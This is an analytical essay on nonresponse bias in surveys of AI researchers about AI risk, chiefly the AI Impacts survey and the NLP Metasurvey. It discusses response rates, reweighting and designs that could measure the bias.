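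Paul Christiano made a similar calculation on the Effective Altruism Forum, in the comments on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). Roughly 40% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extinction-level outcome. Christiano wrote that if concerned researchers were three times as likely to respond, the true figure would be about 20%. He found a threefold effect implausible and would have been surprised even by a twofold one, because the invitation described the survey as about progress in AI. The largest differences in response between demographic groups were about 1.5-fold, so he guessed that the true figure might be 30% or 50%.

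If that is the right order of magnitude, nonresponse threatens some of the survey's findings much more than others. The finding that a substantial minority of researchers see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome is hard to overturn. Even if concerned researchers were three times as likely to respond as the others, about a third of all researchers would still hold that view. The finding that most researchers hold it is fragile, since it would fail if about 17% of concerned researchers and 13% of the others responded, a ratio of only 1.4. The median of 5% would fail too, because it requires at least half of researchers to give 5% or more.

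### The dispute over who stays away

Christiano was replying to a commenter, lilly, who argued that many AI researchers seem unconcerned about the risks and may therefore never have opened the survey. lilly cited a computer science professor, sympathetic to worries about AI, who had said that the results did not match the opinions of friends and colleagues, and added that several leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60%. AI Impacts answers such criticism by citing Hamilton's (2003) analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26% but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. The survey's 15% is therefore respectable for a mailing of its size, but a survey with a normal response rate can still have a large bias.

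Some researchers have said publicly why they did not take part. Dietterich, as noted earlier, declined because of the questions. Margaret Mitchell told Scientific American that she generally ignores emails from strangers asking for more work. She suspected that people who get less email or strongly want to be heard are more likely to answer, and that they tend to be junior. Only Dietterich's reason relates directly to views on risk, while Mitchell's would bias the results only if busy researchers hold different views from the rest.

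AI Impacts tried to attract people regardless of their views by keeping the invitation vague, offering $50, announcing the survey in advance and sending at least four reminders. Payment should reduce bias as well as raise the response rate, since people who answer for the money don't need to be as interested in the subject. But the emails included some of the team's names and affiliations and linked to earlier surveys, so recipients who knew AI Impacts or followed the links could guess that the survey would ask about risk.

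In 2022, the organisation tried invitations with different logos and affiliations, including those of MIRI and Oxford University, and saw no systematic difference in response rates. The trial was informal, and other parts of the invitation changed at the same time. Even equal response rates would not rule out an effect on who responded, because a logo could attract fifty worried researchers and put off fifty sceptics without changing the total.

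The invitation's vague wording could also have selected people by opinion. A researcher who thinks speculating about the future of AI is a waste of time may ignore an invitation on that subject, and would probably have given extinction a low probability. This could happen even if the invitation didn't mention risk.

### What the answers can reveal about the missing people

AI Impacts' evidence on nonresponse is strongest for people who started the survey but skipped questions. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, excluding demographic, free-response and follow-up questions. Respondents had to answer the long-run impact question to continue. Sceptics therefore did not leave the extinction questions blank in large numbers. But 82% of the people with working addresses (15,189 of 18,459) never opened the survey, and the high completion rate among the rest provides little information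 about them.

Another 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. They could see only three pages before having to respond, and AI Impacts points out that only the third mentioned human extinction, and many had probably left by then. Still, if all 492 would have given "extremely bad" less than a 5% chance, the share giving it at least 5% among everyone who opened the survey would be 49% instead of 58%. If 40% of them would have given it at least 5%, the share would be 55%. But they make up only 3% of all nonrespondents, so most of any bias must come from people who never saw a question.

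Only 10.3% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and 7.6% had thought that much about when such machines would arrive. This limits how far enthusiasts could have raised the results. Even if all of the 10.3% gave "extremely bad" at least a 5% chance, removing them would only lower the share of respondents who did so from 58% to 53%. People who had thought little about the subject gave a median extinction probability of 5%, which AI Impacts takes as strong evidence that highly concerned respondents did not produce the headline figure.

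These figures are good evidence against the charge that the survey attracted too many activists, but much weaker evidence against lilly's charge that it attracted too few sceptics. Suppose that, among researchers who rarely think about the future, the unconcerned respond half as often as the concerned. The survey would then overstate concern in this group, and the group's median would look just as reassuring as it does now.

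In 2024, AI Impacts added a link where invitees could explain why they did not want to take part. Twelve of the tens of thousands invited used it. Two gave reasons connected with their opinions, saying they expected such research to help campaigns for slower AI progress or to draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems. AI Impacts suggests from this that something like 10% of nonrespondents might stay away because of their views, though it doubts the figure is that high.

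If 10% of nonrespondents stayed away for such reasons, none of them would give "extremely bad" at least a 5% chance, and all other nonrespondents resemble respondents, then the true share who would give it that chance is 53%. If the proportion who stayed away is instead two in twelve, the true share is 50%. Twelve volunteers are far too few to choose between these figures, and people do not always know their own reasons. Someone who replies "no time" might have made time for the survey, which had an estimated median length of sixteen minutes, if the subject had seemed more important.

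### Comparing respondents with nonrespondents

The AI Impacts team also used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. Grace and colleagues report some differences as ratios between the two samples and others relative to the overall response rate. The right-hand column converts both to approximate response rates.

| Group | Published comparison | Approximate response rate |
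|---|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | 10% |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | 10% |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as people overall | 10% |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as people overall | 13% |
| Everyone | | 15% |

Three of these groups answered the survey about a third less often than average, so Grace and colleagues somewhat overstate the similarity when they write in their abstract that most groups responded at similar rates. The citation figure gives some support to Mitchell's suspicion about junior people. The gender ratio is imprecise because only about one in ten people in either sample were women. If women made up 8% of respondents and 12% of nonrespondents, for example, the difference would only just exceed its margin of error.

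These imbalances could not have changed the headline results much, because the groups gave similar answers. The median probabilities of catastrophe were the same in industry and academia. Among researchers with at least 1,000 citations, 59.0% gave "extremely bad" at least a 5% chance, compared with 57.8% of all respondents. If these highly cited researchers were 20% of respondents, they would be about 29% of the population, and weighting them accordingly would raise the overall figure by 0.1 percentage points.

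Correcting for region would slightly weaken the critics' case. People educated in Asia made up 39% of respondents with a known region, which implies that they made up about 46% of the population. The largest gap considered earlier was that 60% of them gave extinction at least a 10% chance, compared with 39% of everyone else. Even with that gap, weighting responses to match the population would raise the overall share only from 47% to 49%.

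But this check can detect selection by opinion only if opinion is correlated with the traits compared. Consider an invented population of 1,000 researchers in academia and 1,000 in industry, with 400 people in each sector concerned about AI risk. In each sector, 80 of the 400 concerned people and 70 of the 600 others respond. The survey gets 150 responses from each sector, so the respondents match the population by sector. Yet 53% of respondents are concerned, compared with 40% of the population.

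Weak demographic predictors make nonresponse bias harder to rule out. If citations and workplace explain almost none of the variation in risk views, respondents and nonrespondents could match on both traits and still hold very different views about risk.

### When selection distorts a comparison between groups

When opinion affects response rates in the same way in each group, it distorts comparisons between groups less than it distorts overall figures. In the invented example below, AI Impacts invites 1,000 people in each of two regions, of whom 500 are concerned in Region A and 400 in Region B. Unconcerned people always respond at a rate of 12%. Concerned people respond at 18% where opinion affects response and at 12% where it does not.

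| Where concerned people respond more | Concerned respondents, Region A | Concerned respondents, Region B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (true shares) | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Both regions | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Region A only | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Region B only | 50% | 50% | None |

When selection is equally strong in both regions, both shares are 10 points too high and the gap between them is correct. When selection occurs in only one region, the gap doubles or disappears. The overall response rates stay between 12% and 15% in all of these cases, so they would be of little help in detecting the error.

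Equal selection in both regions preserves the ratio between their odds, but the gap in percentage points only approximately. If the true shares were 20% and 10%, the same selection would produce 27% and 14%, widening the gap from 10 points to 13.

Nonresponse could distort the regional gap on the extinction question if concern increased response more in Asia than elsewhere. If the true shares giving at least 10% were equal, the response rate of concerned people relative to unconcerned people would have to be about 1.2 times as high in Asia as elsewhere to produce published shares of 50% in Asia and 45% elsewhere. It would have to be more than twice as high to produce 60% and 39%. Selection could therefore easily account for the smallest gap that fits the published medians, but not for the largest.

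Nonresponse could have biased the American and Asian figures differently, either hiding part of a real gap or exaggerating it. AI Impacts presumes that people who studied in the United States are more likely to recognise its name than people who studied in Asia. If recognition attracts worried researchers or puts off sceptics, it would raise the American figures and hide part of the gap. The payment service could not reward everyone, and in some countries it offered only charitable donations, so people there had less reason to answer a survey that did not interest them. If many of those countries were in Asia, the Asian sample would lean more towards people interested in the subject, and if interested people are also more concerned, the Asian figures would be too high.

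If busy professors respond only when they care about the subject, while students respond for the $50, the survey will overstate concern among professors more than among students. The actual decline in concern with years in the field would then be steeper than the survey shows.

Christiano also argued that nonresponse interferes less with comparisons over time, but that depends on recruitment staying the same. A change in selection by a factor of 1.5 between 2022 and 2023 would produce the fall from 48% to 38% in the share giving "extremely bad" at least a 10% chance, even if nobody changed their mind. AI Impacts expanded its list of venues between the two rounds and has tried different payment amounts over the years, so some change in selection is possible, though one that large would be surprising.

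### Reweighting and its limits

When a survey underrepresents a group, analysts can give each answer from that group more weight. The weight is the group's share of the population divided by its share of respondents. Michael and colleagues compared where their respondents lived with where the summer 2021 members of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional society in NLP, lived.

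| Region of residence | NLP Metasurvey respondents | ACL members | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 58% (about 190 people) | 35% | 0.6 |
| Europe | 23% (about 75) | 29% | 1.3 |
| Asia and Pacific | 8% (about 26) | 26% | 3.3 |
| Elsewhere or not stated | 11% (about 36) | 10% | 0.9 |

With weighting, each answer from Asia and the Pacific would count more than five times as much as one from the United States. If 50% of respondents in Asia and the Pacific and 35% of those elsewhere agreed with the catastrophe statement, the unweighted result would be 36%, as published, and the weighted result would be 39%.

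That correction would rest on about 26 people, and the 50% figure for that group has a margin of error of 19 points. These weights also make the whole survey less precise, so its 327 respondents provide about as much information as 216 people in a sample that needed no weighting.

The problem is worse for individual countries in the region. Residents of Japan made up 0.8% of respondents and 5% of ACL members, so about three people would each need a weight of six. India also had about three respondents, and China had about ten. The team noticed the shortage while the survey was open, posted the survey on the Chinese social network WeChat and emailed many of the most published authors individually, but got few more responses.

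Michael and colleagues decided against weighting because the groups were small and because ACL membership is only a stand-in for their target population, people who had written at least two papers at the association's venues in three years. Many members may not have published that much, and some authors may not be members. Pew Research Center (2025) also left its survey of 1,013 AI experts in the United States unweighted, because no definitive figures exist on the makeup of the country's AI expert population.

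Nonresponse bias is easier to assess in the ESPAI because AI Impacts has a list of everyone it invited and a random sample of nonrespondents to compare with. Joshua Blake, another commenter on Grace's post, suggested weighting the results to correct for nonresponse. He expected the effect to be small, which is probably right for the reasons already given.

The more serious limit is that weighting corrects for nonresponse only if the people who answered in each group resemble those who did not. Michael and colleagues doubted this for Asia, where the few who responded were probably unusual. They had advertised the survey openly through Twitter, the ACL's email list, flyers and personal contacts, and 37% of respondents had heard about it on Twitter. A researcher in Tokyo who follows American colleagues on Twitter may share more of their opinions than the average researcher in Tokyo does. If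 so, giving that person a weight of six would increase Japan's share of the weighted sample without making the results more representative of researchers in Japan.

### Designs that would measure the bias

The most informative approach is to pursue a small random sample of nonrespondents intensively. AI Impacts could draw 400 of the 15,681 people who did not answer in 2023 and contact them by telephone, through colleagues or in person at conferences, with a much larger payment. Suppose 280 of them answered, and 126 of those (45%) gave "extremely bad" at least a 5% chance. The estimate for the whole population would be:

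0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × 45% = 47%

The margin of error from the follow-up sample would be about 5 points, assuming that the 120 people who still refused resemble the 280 who eventually responded. The result would be useful even without that assumption. If none of the 120 were concerned, the true share would be about 35%, and if all of them were, about 61%. That range is less than a third as wide as the 9% to 94% possible without the follow-up.

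AI Impacts has suggested paying some people far more than $50 to estimate nonresponse bias. It says it usually spends about $100,000, or $50 each for some 2,000 people, and the same money would pay 280 people about $350 each. Larger payments may not be enough, however. When a commenter, lilly, proposed offering $100 to a random subset, Grace replied that the team had already tried $100 and that, if anything, it lowered the response rate. lilly doubted that the drop was statistically significant. Personal contact might work better with people who earn too much for a gift card to matter.

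AI Impacts may already have the data to test for nonresponse bias. According to its page on the 2023 survey, the pilot mailing randomly assigned 1,003 people to be offered payment and 1,003 to be offered none, so the opinions of the two groups should differ only by chance. If payment draws in people who would otherwise not respond, the answers from the group offered it should be closer to those of the whole population.

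The page gives neither the response rates nor the answers of the two groups, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose 10% of the unpaid group responded and 58% of them were concerned, while 20% of the paid group responded and 52% were concerned. If payment put nobody off, the people who answered only because of the money must have been 46% concerned:

(0.20 × 52% − 0.10 × 58%) ÷ 0.10 = 46%

A drop from 58% to 46% would suggest that people who are harder to recruit are less worried. But with about 200 paid and 100 unpaid answers, the 6-point difference between the groups would have a margin of error of 12 points. Detecting a difference that small with 80% probability would take about 8,000 paid and 8,000 unpaid invitations, close to the entire 2023 list. The pilot also ran only from 11 to 15 October. AI Impacts then offered payment to the unpaid group too, so only the earliest answers can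 be used to compare paid with unpaid invitations.

Analysts could also compare people who answered at once with those who needed reminders. In 2022, 8–9% of recipients responded at first and about 17% had responded after several reminders, so roughly half the respondents needed more than one email. If late respondents were less concerned than early ones, those who never answered would probably be less concerned still. The comparison would require no new data if AI Impacts kept the date of each response. It is weaker evidence than a follow-up survey, because someone who replies to the fourth email may have been travelling when the first three arrived, and may have little in common with a person who deletes all of them.

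A future survey could also randomly vary the invitation to test the critics' claim that sceptics avoid the survey because they guess what it is about. Half the researchers would receive the usual description, and the other half would be told in advance that some questions concern human extinction. If the second group gave higher estimates, knowing the subject would be attracting worried researchers or driving away sceptics, and the usual description would probably have had the same effect on recipients who already knew AI Impacts. If the two groups gave the same answers, the critics' claim would be much harder to defend.
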